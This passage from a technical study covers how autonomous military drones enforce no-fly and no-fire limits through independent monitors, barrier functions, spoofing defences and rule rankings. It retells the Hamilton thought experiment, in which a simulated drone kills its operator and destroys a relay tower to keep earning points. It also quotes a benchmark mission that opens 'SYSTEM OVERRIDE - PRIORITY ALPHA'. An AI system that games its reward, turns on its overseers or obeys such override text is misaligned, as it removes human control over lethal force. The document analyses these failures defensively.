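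The formula also assumes a straight boundary with free airspace behind the drone. A full reversal of course takes up two radii, or 565 m, so with position error on both sides, a passage between two closed zones must be about 625 m wide for the drone to turn around in it. If the passage is narrower, the software should keep the drone out unless it can leave at the far end. A steeper bank of 45° reduces the still-air margin to about 310 m, but the wings then have to produce 41% more lift than in level flight. A heavily loaded drone may not be able to do that, so the margin should be based on a bank angle that the drone can always reach.

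### Warning and termination boundaries

Safeguard gives each zone three boundaries. The *hard boundary* is the limit itself. The *terminate boundary* lies on the permitted side at a distance ε, the farthest the drone could travel after the system ends its flight, for example by cutting power to the motors. The *warning boundary* is farther from the limit, at a distance that depends on ε multiplied by an adjustable factor greater than 1. Both distances grow with the drone's speed. When the drone reaches the warning boundary, Safeguard alerts the autopilot, which can still steer away. If the drone reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard treats it as out of control and signals a separate mechanism, independent of the autopilot, to end the flight.

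Young and colleagues tested this on an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley centre. In one series of tests, the drone repeatedly crossed a boundary while Safeguard only recorded what it would have done. It produced no false alarms and missed no crossings. In another test, the drone flew at 8 m/s towards a closed zone above a road junction. The warning made it stop and back away three times, each time closer to the zone because it was flying more slowly. The team then simulated a failed autopilot that ignored the warning, and the terminate signal made the drone land before it reached the zone.

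Landing on command avoided damaging the test drones, but it did not show how far a drone falls without power. In *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020) connected Safeguard to an explosive wire cutter on the motor cable. Their campaign included 48 flights, two of which ended with a real power cut. In the first of these two, the drone unexpectedly shot upwards when the operator switched to automatic flight, then began an emergency descent and drifted with the wind towards the boundary. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but Safeguard cut the power, and the drone came down inside the permitted area.

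The first drone fell from 39 m and travelled about 18 m horizontally, 6 m more than a calculation without wind or air resistance predicted. The team's setting for these effects was too low. The second drone fell from about 29 m and travelled 15 m, 3 m more than the simple calculation predicted. From these two falls, Geuther and colleagues estimated that each knot of wind adds 0.57 m of travel from a height of 30 m, and they chose a 10 m buffer for winds of up to 15 knots. A simulation with varied wind and air resistance supported that buffer, but the two drones fell in winds of only 6 and 8 knots.

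Cutting the power suits a small multirotor over an empty field, but the armed drone in the example would glide on and crash with its weapons aboard, perhaps in the corridor it was supposed to avoid. For this drone, it is better for the monitor to take over at the terminate boundary, 430 m from the corridor in still air, and begin a turn at 30° of bank. The warning comes at 1.5 times that distance, about 650 m, which gives the planner just over 5 seconds to choose a turn that suits the mission. Ending the flight remains an option if the controls fail and the drone does not turn, but the force has to decide beforehand where a crash would be acceptable.

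### Planning routes around zones

A route planner can keep the drone from coming near these boundaries. It expands each closed zone by the margin, divides the rest of the map into possible legs, discards every leg that crosses a zone and searches the remaining legs for the shortest route. This guarantees that no planned leg crosses a stored zone, but the guarantee holds for the real flight only if the zones are correct and unchanged and the drone stays close to the planned route.

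Vagal and colleagues combined two geometric tools for this. *Alpha shapes* are outlines of adjustable tightness that software draws around a set of points. *Voronoi diagrams* divide a map into regions according to which point is nearest, which can help a planner find ways between obstacles. They computed 1,309 geofences from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. Their outlines fitted the physical sites more tightly than polygons drawn automatically, but took 1 to 2 seconds longer to generate. In the simulator, the drone changed its heading when its route might enter a restricted place, and it made an emergency landing if the user overrode the change.

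A tight outline around the clinic prevents needless detours, but if the map shows only the main building, an outline that follows its walls leaves out patients in tents in the yard. Planning the route also gives no protection once a gust or a fault has pushed the drone off it, so something else has to check the drone's commands in flight.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* turns the boundary into a condition on every command. Let h be the drone's distance from the fence, positive on the permitted side. In its simplest form, the condition is

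dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which the distance changes and γ is a constant that the designers choose. With γ at 0.1 per second, the drone may approach at 40 m/s when it is 400 m away, at 20 m/s when it is 200 m away, and not at all when it reaches the fence. A drone that starts on the permitted side and always meets the condition can never cross. A *safety filter* takes the command that the autopilot wants to give and changes it as little as possible to meet the condition.

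Enforcing a boundary is difficult for a fixed-wing aircraft because it has to roll before it turns, so its controls do not change its direction immediately. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) compares three solutions in simulation, with an aircraft flying at about 160 m/s. The first is a filter that uses the aircraft's position and velocity but not its bank angle. It avoided a collision by making the aircraft climb and accelerate, but near a geofence it commanded the aircraft to stop in mid-air.

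The second solution also included the rate of turn, using a method called *backstepping*. Its aircraft climbed and turned left to avoid another one, then turned right and flew along two fences without crossing them. The third solution calculated a safe velocity, which the existing flight controller then followed. This was simpler and also kept the aircraft safe, but needed larger control movements.

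Molnar and colleagues prove that their filters keep the modelled aircraft within its limits, but the model assumes that the aircraft always points exactly where it is going and leaves out wind. The proof also places no limit on how hard the aircraft can roll, pitch or accelerate, so the team tuned the controllers until the commands looked reasonable in the simulations. When several fences are combined, the proof holds only if the aircraft can satisfy all their constraints at once, which nobody can yet guarantee for every combination.

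The missing limits would matter for the drone in the example. Suppose it uses the simple condition with γ at 0.1 and can avoid the fence only by turning at 30° of bank. Heading straight for the fence, it just meets the condition at 400 m, but breaks it a moment later even if it starts turning at once, because the first part of a turn hardly reduces the speed of approach. To meet the condition throughout, it has to start turning √(400² + 283²), or about 490 m, from the fence, before any allowance for wind, delay or position error, although the turn itself needs only 283 m. Raising γ to 0.2 lowers the starting distance to about 350 m.

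Combining many zones can also make the limits stricter than necessary. Molnar and colleagues merge all limits into one smooth function, which adds an extra margin of up to ln(N)/κ, where N is the number of limits and κ is a smoothing setting. With their three limits and κ at 0.007 per metre, that is up to 157 m. With a hundred limits it could reach 658 m, but only if the drone were equally close to all of them. Designers can raise κ to reduce the extra margin, but the function then changes more abruptly where two limits meet.

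The team also ran the second filter on a detailed model of the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with a neural network as the main controller. The filter again prevented a collision, but the test did not include a geofence. The team left trials on real aircraft for later.

### Runtime assurance

Molnar and colleagues describe their filter as a form of runtime assurance, in which a simpler mechanism overrides a complex controller before it breaks a limit. Another form uses a monitor to switch between two controllers. In each cycle, the monitor predicts the path the drone would take if it followed the planner's command for one more cycle and then began a fixed backup manoeuvre. If that path stays out of the closed zone, the monitor lets the command through; otherwise, it starts the backup immediately.

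The guarantee holds because the drone begins with a backup that works and the monitor never accepts a command that would leave it without one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between an allowed state and a safe one with a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is in an allowed state because it has not hit the wall, but it is not in a safe one because it cannot stop in time. The same is true of the drone when it is 300 m from H7 and flying straight at it.

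The argument depends on an accurate prediction and on a backup that works for as long as necessary. A car can brake and stay where it is, but the drone's backup should end in a circle inside permitted airspace. A 10 m/s wind moves a circle flown at constant bank 600 m downwind every minute, so the backup controller has to correct for the drift.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe a real case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system that the Air Force had fitted less than two years earlier then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The case shows that an automatic override can work on a fast jet without the pilot's help, but one rescue is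 not enough to estimate a failure rate.

### A monitor outside the learned planner

The planner on a modern drone may be a neural network trained on examples or by trial and error. In *Computing on the Fly*, the report of a December 2025 workshop on civil drones, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) warn that such networks may respect constraints in training but violate them in new situations. They recommend developing platforms with runtime monitoring and safe fallbacks, which they expect to take three to five years. They expect methods for verifying networks with millions of parameters to take five to eight years.

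With a separate monitor, engineers do not have to wait for those methods. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor does not become harder to check as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check whenever the main controller changes. This is particularly useful when developers retrain the planner every few weeks. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the planner. If it heads for H7 every minute, the monitor may keep the vehicle out, but the vehicle will not complete its mission.

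If developers train a planner with the monitor switched on, it may also learn to fly the vehicle straight at boundaries and rely on the monitor to turn it away. They can discourage this by penalising each intervention during training, and they should count interventions in flight.

The boundary monitor's hardware also has to be separate from the autopilot's. Young and colleagues note that commercial geofences typically run on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot, so one software crash can disable both. The monitor needs its own processor, power supply and source of position. If it gets its position from the planner, any error in that position will affect both.

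The monitor must be able to take over the control surfaces and engine, and it must control the weapon-release circuit, because a faulty planner cannot be relied on to respond to an alarm. It is sensible to keep that circuit open unless the monitor closes it for one approved release, so that the weapons stay locked if the monitor fails. The monitor should also read the target coordinates from the weapon. If it checks the coordinates the planner reports, and the planner has loaded different ones into the weapon, it will approve a strike on the wrong target.

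Movement and release limits can interfere with each other. Suppose the drone has to point a laser at the target until the weapon lands, 25 seconds after release. Flying straight, it covers 1,000 m in that time. If it releases the weapon 1,200 m from H7, the monitor must turn it away from the corridor after about 19 seconds, and the turn could take the laser off the target before the weapon lands. The weapon might then hit people the release check was meant to protect. The monitor should therefore allow the release only if the drone can keep the laser on the target until impact without crossing a boundary. On a straight course in still air, this requires about 1,430 m of free airspace ahead.

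### Jamming and spoofing

All these methods assume that the drone knows roughly where it is, but *jamming* can drown out the satellite signals it relies on, and *spoofing* can replace them with false ones. Young and colleagues concluded that the satellite receivers and cheap motion sensors on most drones cannot be relied on for safety-critical use, because of jamming, weak signals and reflections. Accuracy also depends on where the antennas are mounted. Geuther and colleagues reduced their position errors considerably by moving the antennas from a tray under the drone to its upper deck.

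Safeguard's designers added a second source of position to compensate for the weaknesses of GPS. It uses Locata, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground. This works at a test site, but few forces could install such a network in enemy territory. The version that Geuther and colleagues flew instead compared two GPS sources and ended the flight if either failed or the two diverged too far. This catches a broken receiver but is much weaker against spoofing, since one false signal may give both sources the same wrong position.

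A spoofer can also shift the reported position gradually. A drift of 2 m/s uses up the drone's 30 m error allowance in 15 seconds and produces a 400 m error after 200 seconds. The drone can check the satellite position against an estimate based on airspeed, heading and wind, but if it knows the wind only to within 3 m/s, a false drift of 2 m/s looks like an ordinary change in the wind. A camera that matches the ground to stored images gives a more independent check, at least in clear weather over distinctive terrain.

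Jamming is easier to detect, and the software can respond by increasing its estimate of the position error. Suppose the drone flies a circle of 300 m radius, centred midway between H7 and the western edge of the engagement area, which are 3,500 m apart. It then comes no closer than 1,450 m to H7. If the estimated error starts at 30 m and grows by 2 m/s, it stays below that distance for almost 12 minutes. After that, the software can no longer rule out that the drone is inside H7.

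The drone can use that time to fly away from the corridor, provided its heading comes from a sensor that jamming does not affect. It can also climb, since a pressure altimeter works without satellites. H7 ends 450 m above the ground, so at 800 m the drone would be clear of the helicopters wherever it was, if it is allowed to use that airspace. Landing or ending the flight is more drastic. A rule that ends every flight as soon as the satellite position fails would let an enemy bring down drones with a jammer, possibly onto houses.

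A weapon limit allows a much simpler response when the drone's position is uncertain, because the drone can stop firing while it keeps flying. The software should block every release once the possible position error exceeds the figure used in the release checks. When the satellite signal returns, the software should keep the block until another source has confirmed the position, because an enemy can jam the true signal and then transmit a false one.

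### Ground and sea vehicles

A ground vehicle can usually stop, so its margin is the distance it covers before braking plus its braking distance, v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 10 m/s with a 1-second delay, it needs 22.5 m if it brakes at 4 m/s², and 60 m on ice, where it might brake at only 1 m/s². Position error adds to both figures. Stopping is a simple backup, but a vehicle that stops on a narrow bridge can block an ambulance.

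A boat that stops its engine continues to drift. A current of 1 m/s carries it 600 m in ten minutes, so the boat needs power to stay outside a closed area. Satellite signals do not reach underwater vehicles, so their position error grows until they surface or pick up a sound beacon. The margin around every boundary has to grow with that error.

### Blocking or warning: the DJI case

DJI, a leading maker of civilian drones, has moved from blocking flights in restricted areas to warning operators about them. Under its earlier system, as Vagal and colleagues described it in 2021, a drone could not take off inside a no-fly zone, and if it entered one, the operator lost control and the drone landed at once. DJI changed this in the United States on 13 January 2025. Its app still warns users near places such as airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires, but Engadget's *DJI will no longer block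 US users from flying drones* reported that it no longer stops them from flying in. Europe had received the update in early 2024, and DJI (2025) announced in November that all remaining markets would follow.

DJI's *Get The Facts* defends the change by citing the principle that the operator bears final responsibility. The company replaced its own map data for the United States with official FAA data, a clear improvement. DJI also maintains that the system was always meant to educate and never to enforce, which is hard to reconcile with a drone that would not take off, or that landed against its operator's wishes.

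The argument about responsibility is stronger, because a manufacturer has no public authority to close airspace, and the operator is legally answerable for the flight and usually knows more about it. But an alert does not stop a careless or malicious operator, and the people near the airport have no say in the choice.

A military commander who sets a no-fire area has the authority that DJI lacked and can decide whether the operator may override it. This weakens the case for leaving the final decision to the operator, especially for the clinic, whose patients cannot protect themselves against a mistake. The case is stronger for corridor H7, where an operator with a working link may know that the helicopters have already left and can ask the controlling agency for permission to cross.

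DJI's change also shows how easily an update can remove blocking. After users connected the app to the internet and pressed "Update", the same aircraft could enter zones that had been closed to them. Whoever can change the software or its settings decides whether the drone enforces a limit, regardless of the order. A force that buys drones with a built-in geofence needs to control the software and settings itself, and to require approval from the command that set a limit before anyone changes a block to a warning.

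## Which limit prevails when limits or mission goals conflict

A drone over an engagement area can face three kinds of conflict. Its mission conflicts with a limit when the shortest route to the target cuts through corridor H7. Two limits conflict when a kill box covers part of the battalion's no-fire area. Orders from two headquarters conflict when a division orders a strike that the battalion has forbidden. Software can resolve a conflict between the mission and a hard limit alone, because the limit always prevails. For overlapping limits, staff must write a rule in advance, and a commander must settle disputes between headquarters.

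### The mission against a limit

Suppose a planner loses 1,000 points for each second the drone spends in H7 without authorisation and gains 5,000 points for completing the mission. To complete the mission, the planner will accept any breach shorter than 5 seconds, during which the drone can travel up to 200 m. A hard constraint rules out every breach, even one lasting a tenth of a second.

A penalty also weakens when the mission's value rises. If the staff raise the target's priority so that the mission is worth 30,000 points, the planner will accept breaches of up to 30 seconds. The drone needs only 25 seconds to cross the corridor, so it can now fly straight through. Nobody has edited the limit, and the helicopter crews have no way of knowing that it no longer protects them. Using expected values can also weaken the penalty, because the planner then counts a one-in-ten chance of a 40-second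 breach as 4 seconds and accepts it for 5,000 points.

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force officer who worked on AI testing, told a conference a story about this kind of scoring. In it, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles, but its operator sometimes refused permission, so the drone killed the operator. After its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed the operator's orders. Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run, so it is not evidence of how any drone has behaved.

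The story does illustrate a design error, because each penalty blocks one way of earning points and leaves others open. The release rule for the drone in the example removes the incentive to attack the tower, because each strike needs a valid approval and without the tower the drone would receive no new approvals and earn nothing. This works only if the check runs outside the planner and the planner cannot produce approvals itself.

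### A permissive measure over a restrictive one

Suppose a division opens a kill box that covers part of the battalion's no-fire area. A program that checks the measures in order and stops at the first match may find the kill box first and allow a strike among the patrols.

The appendix of *JP 3-09* that defines these measures has no general rule for overlaps, but its definitions favour the restriction. Forces may fire into a free-fire area or a kill box without further coordination *with the headquarters that set it*. The division's kill box therefore removes the need for the division's consent but leaves the battalion's requirement in place. Likewise, a coordinated fire line does not remove the duty to coordinate the airspace that the shells pass through.

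In 2010, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised commanders to use no-fire areas and restrictive fire areas, whenever possible, to protect friendly forces beyond the fire support coordination line. This supports the same reading, because the advice would be pointless if that permissive line cancelled the restrictions beyond it.

A permissive measure can lift a restriction where doctrine gives it that effect, so a rule that the restrictive measure always prevails would be too simple. Units normally may not fire across the boundary with a neighbouring unit unless they coordinate first, but *JP 3-09* makes an exception for fires beyond a measure such as a coordinated fire line. The software therefore needs to encode exactly which consents each measure waives.

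Let Q be the set of consents that the measures affecting a shot require, W the consents that a permissive measure expressly waives, and G the consents that the drone holds. Then:

measures allow release = every consent in Q − W is also in G

In the example, Q contains the consents of the division, the terminal attack controller and the battalion. The kill box waives the first two. The drone still needs the battalion's consent and does not have it, so the software blocks the release. The order in which the program reads the measures does not change the result. For the clinic, designers can add to Q a consent that nobody can issue.

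### Two headquarters in dispute

A division's strike order should not automatically override a battalion's no-fire area, because the battalion may have drawn the area an hour ago around a patrol that the division does not know about. With automatic precedence, one large free-fire area set by a division would also erase every small no-fire area inside it. Giving precedence to the newest message is no better, because a system that resends an old order after an outage would give it a new timestamp.

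Doctrine leaves conflicts between limits or mission goals for commanders to resolve. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, if a commander who runs strikes across the theatre has a plan that would do harm inside a land commander's area, that commander must change the plan, settle the matter with the land commander or consult the joint force commander. If neighbouring corps set their fire support coordination lines at different depths, the joint force commander may combine them into one line.

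Both procedures involve discussions that a drone cannot conduct in flight, so until it receives a decision, it should obey both headquarters' restrictions and report the conflict. The division commander can still prevail by ordering the battalion to lift the area. This gives the battalion a chance to mention its patrol before the drone receives a signed change that names the area.

American commanders under a multinational command follow its doctrine where the United States has ratified it. They follow unratified doctrine only where it applies and is consistent with US law, regulations and doctrine. Drones from two allied nations in the same area may therefore have different limits, so each record has to state which nation's forces it binds.

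### When every action breaks a limit

A drone cannot always obey every restriction. Suppose it finishes its task at 16:00 with 18 minutes of battery left. Its base is 24 km away, a 10-minute flight, and only one corridor leads there. At that moment a headquarters closes part of the corridor until 16:30 with a restricted operations zone for helicopters evacuating wounded soldiers. The zone begins 12 km from the drone and is 4 km deep, so the drone can reach its edge at 16:05 and would need 100 seconds to cross it.

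The base is 5 minutes from the edge of the zone. The battery runs out at 16:18, so the drone has to enter by 16:13, which is 17 minutes before the zone reopens.

| Option | Limit it breaks | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold at the edge | None at first; after 16:13 the drone cannot reach its base, and at 16:18 it comes down outside an approved site | People under an uncontrolled descent |
| Land in a field | Landing only at approved sites | People in the field; capture of the weapons and lists |
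| Ditch in a lake | Landing only at approved sites; preserving the drone | People on the water; weapons on the lake bed |
| Cross the zone | The restricted operations zone, for 100 seconds | Helicopter crews and the wounded |
| Ask a person | None | The answer may come too late |

The drone should request entry at once, because the organisation that owns the zone can authorise it, and an authorised crossing breaks no limit. The helicopters may also have finished early. The drone should then fly to the edge of the zone and circle there while it waits for an answer, which is the only reason to hold. If it has no permission by 16:13, it should land in the field while it still has enough power to choose its approach.

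The plan cannot depend on a reply. In a case that Hobbs and colleagues describe, an unconscious F-16 pilot could not respond to two cockpit warnings and three radio calls from his instructor. The force has to choose and survey the field and the lake before launch, because a drone with five minutes of power left cannot do it.

### Ranked rules and minimum violation

To choose the field over the crossing, the software needs a ranking of the limits. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, propose one for self-driving cars. Each rule scores every possible outcome, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with priorities between them. In one of their examples, a car crosses a double line to avoid a collision because the rule against collisions ranks higher.

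The drone's options might score as follows, with the most important rule on the left.

| Option | People at risk on the ground | Seconds in the zone | Lands outside approved sites | Drone lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land in the field | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ditch in the lake | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross without permission | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold until power fails | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The software compares the options' scores in the first column and moves to the next column only to break ties, as in alphabetical order. It eliminates holding in the first column and crossing in the second. The field and the lake tie until the last column, where the field scores better. If a camera shows two people in the field, the field's first score becomes 2 and the software chooses the lake. If the force ranks approved landing sites above the zone, the drone will cross among the helicopters.

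A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes *incomparable* rules, which have no priority over each other, from *equivalent* rules, which share the same rank. If the zone rule and the landing rule are incomparable, the rulebook ranks neither crossing the zone nor landing in the field as better. Censi and colleagues value leaving rules unranked because developers can then settle details that the specification does not need to fix. For the drone, this would let a programmer decide how much risk the helicopter crews bear.

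How violations are scored matters as much as how the limits are ranked. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes the violation at one moment from the violation over a whole journey, and designers have to choose how to combine the momentary violations into one score. Suppose one route stays 20 m inside the zone for 60 seconds, while another goes 300 m deep but leaves after 15 seconds. Scoring by greatest depth favours the first route and scoring by time favours the second, but neither score measures how close the drone comes to a helicopter.

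Strict ranking also handles uncertainty badly. If the chance of hitting someone is 1.0% in one field and 1.1% in another, the ranking favors the first field even if the enemy is certain to capture the drone there. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) addresses uncertain outcomes. A simpler remedy is to treat differences smaller than the error in the estimates as ties.

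*Minimum-violation planning* starts from a goal that the vehicle can reach only by breaking some rules. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm that guarantees that the vehicle reaches its goal while violating the safety rules as little as possible. Much of the outcome therefore depends on the choice of goal. If the goal is the home runway, the drone has to cross the zone, and the planner can only look for the least harmful way through. If the goal is to come down without hurting anyone, the drone can land in the field and stay clear of the helicopters.

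*Relaxation variables* allow a planner to breach a limit by a measured amount. Suppose a ground vehicle has to pass between a clinic and a friendly camp that are 160 m apart, and should stay at least 100 m from each. No path satisfies both limits. Let s₁ and s₂ be the shortfalls in the distances to the clinic and the camp. They must add up to at least 40 m, and the planner minimises the total penalty for them.

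If the penalty is 10 points per metre of shortfall at the clinic and 1 point per metre at the camp, the planner takes the whole 40 m from the camp's margin. Many planners square the shortfalls instead, because smooth functions are easier to optimise. The penalty is then 10s₁² + s₂², where s₁ and s₂ are the shortfalls at the clinic and the camp, and it is lowest when the planner takes 3.6 m from the clinic and 36.4 m from the camp. The clinic's margin still shrinks, even though the weight of 10 was meant to give it priority. To protect that margin completely, designers must give the clinic's limit no relaxation variable.

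Relaxing a limit also weakens any proof that depends on it. Molnar and colleagues note that engineers can add limits on an aircraft's controls to a safety filter and relax the safety condition so that a solution always exists, but doing so forfeits the formal guarantee. The software should log each relaxation and report it to the operator, who may otherwise believe the original limit still holds.

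### Who fixes the ranking

Censi and colleagues suggest that the priorities for cars should ideally come from national regulation based on public debate, with developers resolving the remaining ambiguities. In a military force, the commander responsible for the mission can instead approve the complete ranking before launch, after the headquarters that set the limits, a legal adviser and the engineers have reviewed it. The engineers can show which option the ranking selects in cases such as the closed corridor, but choosing between risks to helicopter crews and risks to villagers is not a technical decision.

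Approving the ranking in flight is a poor substitute for approving it beforehand, because the ranking matters most when time is short or the link has failed. The approved ranking should also stay fixed. Under the rulebook method, a new rule is certain to preserve the existing preferences only if it has the lowest priority. A new rule near the top can reverse earlier choices, so it requires another review. Adding a second clinic to the no-strike list is a smaller change because an existing rule already covers it.

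The reviewers should also look for rankings that put the force's reputation ahead of people's safety. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car can hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle, and it hits the obstacle because it would be at fault for hitting the vehicle. A similar rule could make a drone choose an accident that another headquarters would be blamed for, even if it hurt more people.

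### Why weapon release needs a different default

In Censi and colleagues' method, no situation counts as impossible, so the vehicle has to choose the least bad outcome even when all of them are terrible. This suits fixed-wing drones, because they cannot stop in mid-air.

The same approach is dangerous for weapons. A planner that has to choose the least bad strike will always strike something. The software must therefore include "do not release" among the options, and no mission goal may rank above a limit on force. The planner can then hold fire, which breaks none of those limits, whenever every possible strike would break one.

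Holding fire is the better default because the drone can usually fire later if approval arrives, but nobody can undo a strike. Holding fire can also cost lives, for instance when a patrol needs help and nobody has invoked the self-defence exception, although another aircraft or an artillery unit may be able to help. Flight has no comparable default, because circling drains the battery, landing may hurt someone and crossing a closed zone may cause a collision.

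The default also stops working after release, since a laser-guided weapon still lands somewhere if the drone switches the laser off. The release check therefore has to identify a safe place to steer the weapon if the operator calls off the attack, and the designers have to confirm that the weapon can still reach it.

### Humanitarian law as formulas

Some researchers have tried to make software compute the legal tests themselves. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, outline a hypothetical targeting system that does so. For each possible attack, a learned model estimates the military advantage MA and the incidental harm to civilians IH. Explicit rules then test those numbers. An attack passes the proportionality test if

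IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the highest acceptable ratio. Other modules check treaties, the commander's goals and whether a less harmful option exists. Only attacks that pass every test reach the last step, which ranks them by military advantage.

The benefit of this order is that a target's value cannot outweigh breaking a treaty. Within the proportionality test, however, greater advantage still permits more harm, as it does in law. If p is 0.5, a target with an advantage of 4 allows harm of up to 2. Raising its advantage to 40 allows harm of up to 20, so whoever assigns the advantage scores largely decides how much harm is acceptable.

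Two of the other formulas give questionable results. One is meant to minimise harm, but it selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose a small bomb scores 2.0 for harm and 8 for advantage, while a large one scores 2.4 and 10. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.24, so the system chooses the large bomb although it does more harm. The law does let commanders reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage, but the formula makes this trade-off automatically.

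Another formula expresses the duty to choose, among targets that offer a similar advantage, the one whose attack endangers civilians least. As printed, it selects the second target in the comparison whenever the advantages are not similar, so swapping the order of the two targets changes the choice.

Programmers could repair both formulas, but the numbers that go into them are a harder problem. Kwik and colleagues propose that people score possible results by hand and that a model learn from those scores, although they acknowledge that these legal assessments are often described as qualitative and subjective. Their position paper does not claim that the system is feasible and leaves its verification to later work. A force could use such an estimate to block a strike but never to approve one. An error would then at worst prevent a lawful attack, and a commander would still have to make the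 legal judgement for every strike that went ahead.

### Language models that plan flights

Recent experiments control drones with planners based on large language models, programs that learn from text and can turn a written request into a series of commands. *PEACE* (2026) describes a planner that receives its mission rules in a fixed instruction and the drone's current state in a second message. A separate safety layer checks every motion command before it reaches the autopilot, enforcing an altitude band and a horizontal fence around the take-off point. The layer changes an altitude outside the band to the nearest permitted one, but aborts a command that would cross the fence and returns a structured failure report so that the planner can try again.

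Because the check is purely geometric, engineers can verify it without analysing the language model. However, once a drone has more than these two limits, correcting a command is riskier than rejecting it. Suppose the drone may fly no higher than 300 m above ground, and the planner orders a climb to 800 m to pass over H7, the helicopter corridor that extends from 150 to 450 m. If the layer reduces the altitude to 300 m, it puts the drone in the middle of the corridor. The layer should therefore test the corrected command against every other limit before the drone carries it out.

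*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) gives language models ten written missions, some of which a model can pass only by refusing. One mission is to fly to the nearest hospital and back inside a flight boundary, and to look for a closer hospital if the first is out of range. Another is to fly 50 km north, and a third begins "SYSTEM OVERRIDE - PRIORITY ALPHA".

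Anyone can type an override prompt that claims high priority, so the model's refusal should not be the only protection. If lifting a limit requires a signed record that the monitor verifies, a message alone cannot lift it, even if the model accepts the claim. Ten missions are also weak evidence of reliability. Even ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence, if the missions were a random sample of real use.

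*α³-Bench* (2026) requires every trajectory to stay within set altitude and area limits, and tests whether drone agents adapt to changing network conditions. It gives a score of zero to any dialogue that breaks the required data format. Correct formatting lets other software read a plan, but that plan can still send the drone into a closed zone.

These set-ups mainly test whether a planner respects a limit or recovers after a refusal. The closed corridor is a different problem because every new plan for reaching the base before the battery runs out fails for the same reason. A planner that keeps trying will drain the battery, so the software needs a deadline after which it follows the approved ranking.

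### Commander override

There is a strong argument for letting commanders lift any limit. *JP 3-09* calls the commander's judgement "paramount in all situations", and the commander is answerable for what the force does. Stored limits can also be wrong. Suppose the clinic's outline lies 300 m from the real compound and covers an enemy mortar that is shelling a village. A commander who sees the mistake on live video but cannot lift the block cannot use the vehicle to stop the shelling.

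The commander can ask for a correction instead of an override. A signed new outline lifts the block on the mortar position and protects the real clinic, whereas an override lifts the block but leaves the clinic unprotected. But a correction takes time, because a second person has to check the new outline against an image. If this takes ten minutes and no other weapon is within reach, villagers may die because of the limit. A force that rules out overrides has to accept that possibility openly.

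The main argument against overrides is that a commander who wants to lift a block is usually short of time and confident about the target, and may be mistaken about it. Officers reportedly proceeded despite warnings before the strike on the school in Minab. Overrides can also become a habit, and they give an intruder with stolen credentials the same power as the commander.

Supporters of overrides answer that good design can reduce these risks. The software could require two officers to approve each override and restrict it as tightly as any other approval. These measures help against haste and stolen credentials, but less against a shared mistake, because two officers who look at the same outdated image are likely to agree. The second officer should therefore have to consult a separate source, such as a newer image or someone on the ground.

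Whether a limit should allow overrides depends on the limit. The no-fire area and the restricted zone already allow exceptions, and whoever grants them knows which troops or aircraft would be at risk. Movement limits in general need some form of exception, because a monitor that refuses every crossing could force a failing drone down onto a village. The weapons block protecting the clinic is the best candidate for having no override in flight. The patients have no part in the decision, the vehicle can always hold fire before release, and a signed correction can still fix a wrong outline. A correction should be able to move or enlarge the protected area but never delete it, because deletion would have the same effect as an override.

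## Keeping limits current through order cycles and lost links

A signed correction can fix a wrong outline only once it reaches the drone. Until then, the drone enforces a *stale constraint*, a stored limit that no longer matches the order in force or the situation on the ground. A change must pass through several people and machines before the drone can apply it.

Suppose the battalion in the example sends a patrol to a farm outside its no-fire area and wants a second no-fire area around the farm. The delays in the table are invented.

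| Step | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The patrol leader radios the new position | 4 |
| Approval | The battalion draws the area and approves it | 6 |
| Publication | Staff enter the shape, and a second person checks it | 8 |
| Transmission | The message travels through the ground station to the drone | 3 |
| Loading | The drone checks the message and puts the area in force | 1 |
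| Acknowledgement | The drone's confirmation reaches the battalion | 1 |

The area takes effect after 22 minutes. A patrol walking at 1.4 m/s can cover 1.8 km in that time, so the new area may surround ground that the patrol has already left. A faster radio link would save at most 3 of the 22 minutes, because human work takes 18 of them. Requesting the area before the patrol moves would help more. The patrol then waits for the drone's acknowledgement before setting out, and the battalion keeps the old area in force until the patrol has left it.

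### The tasking cycle and its updates

The regular order cycle is much slower. *JP 3-30*, the American joint doctrine on air operations, gives a planning cycle of 72 to 96 hours for an air tasking order that normally covers 24 hours. The other components normally submit requests for air support and offers of spare aircraft at least 36 hours before the order takes effect. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) gives 44 to 96 hours for the whole process, with detailed planning starting 72 hours ahead.

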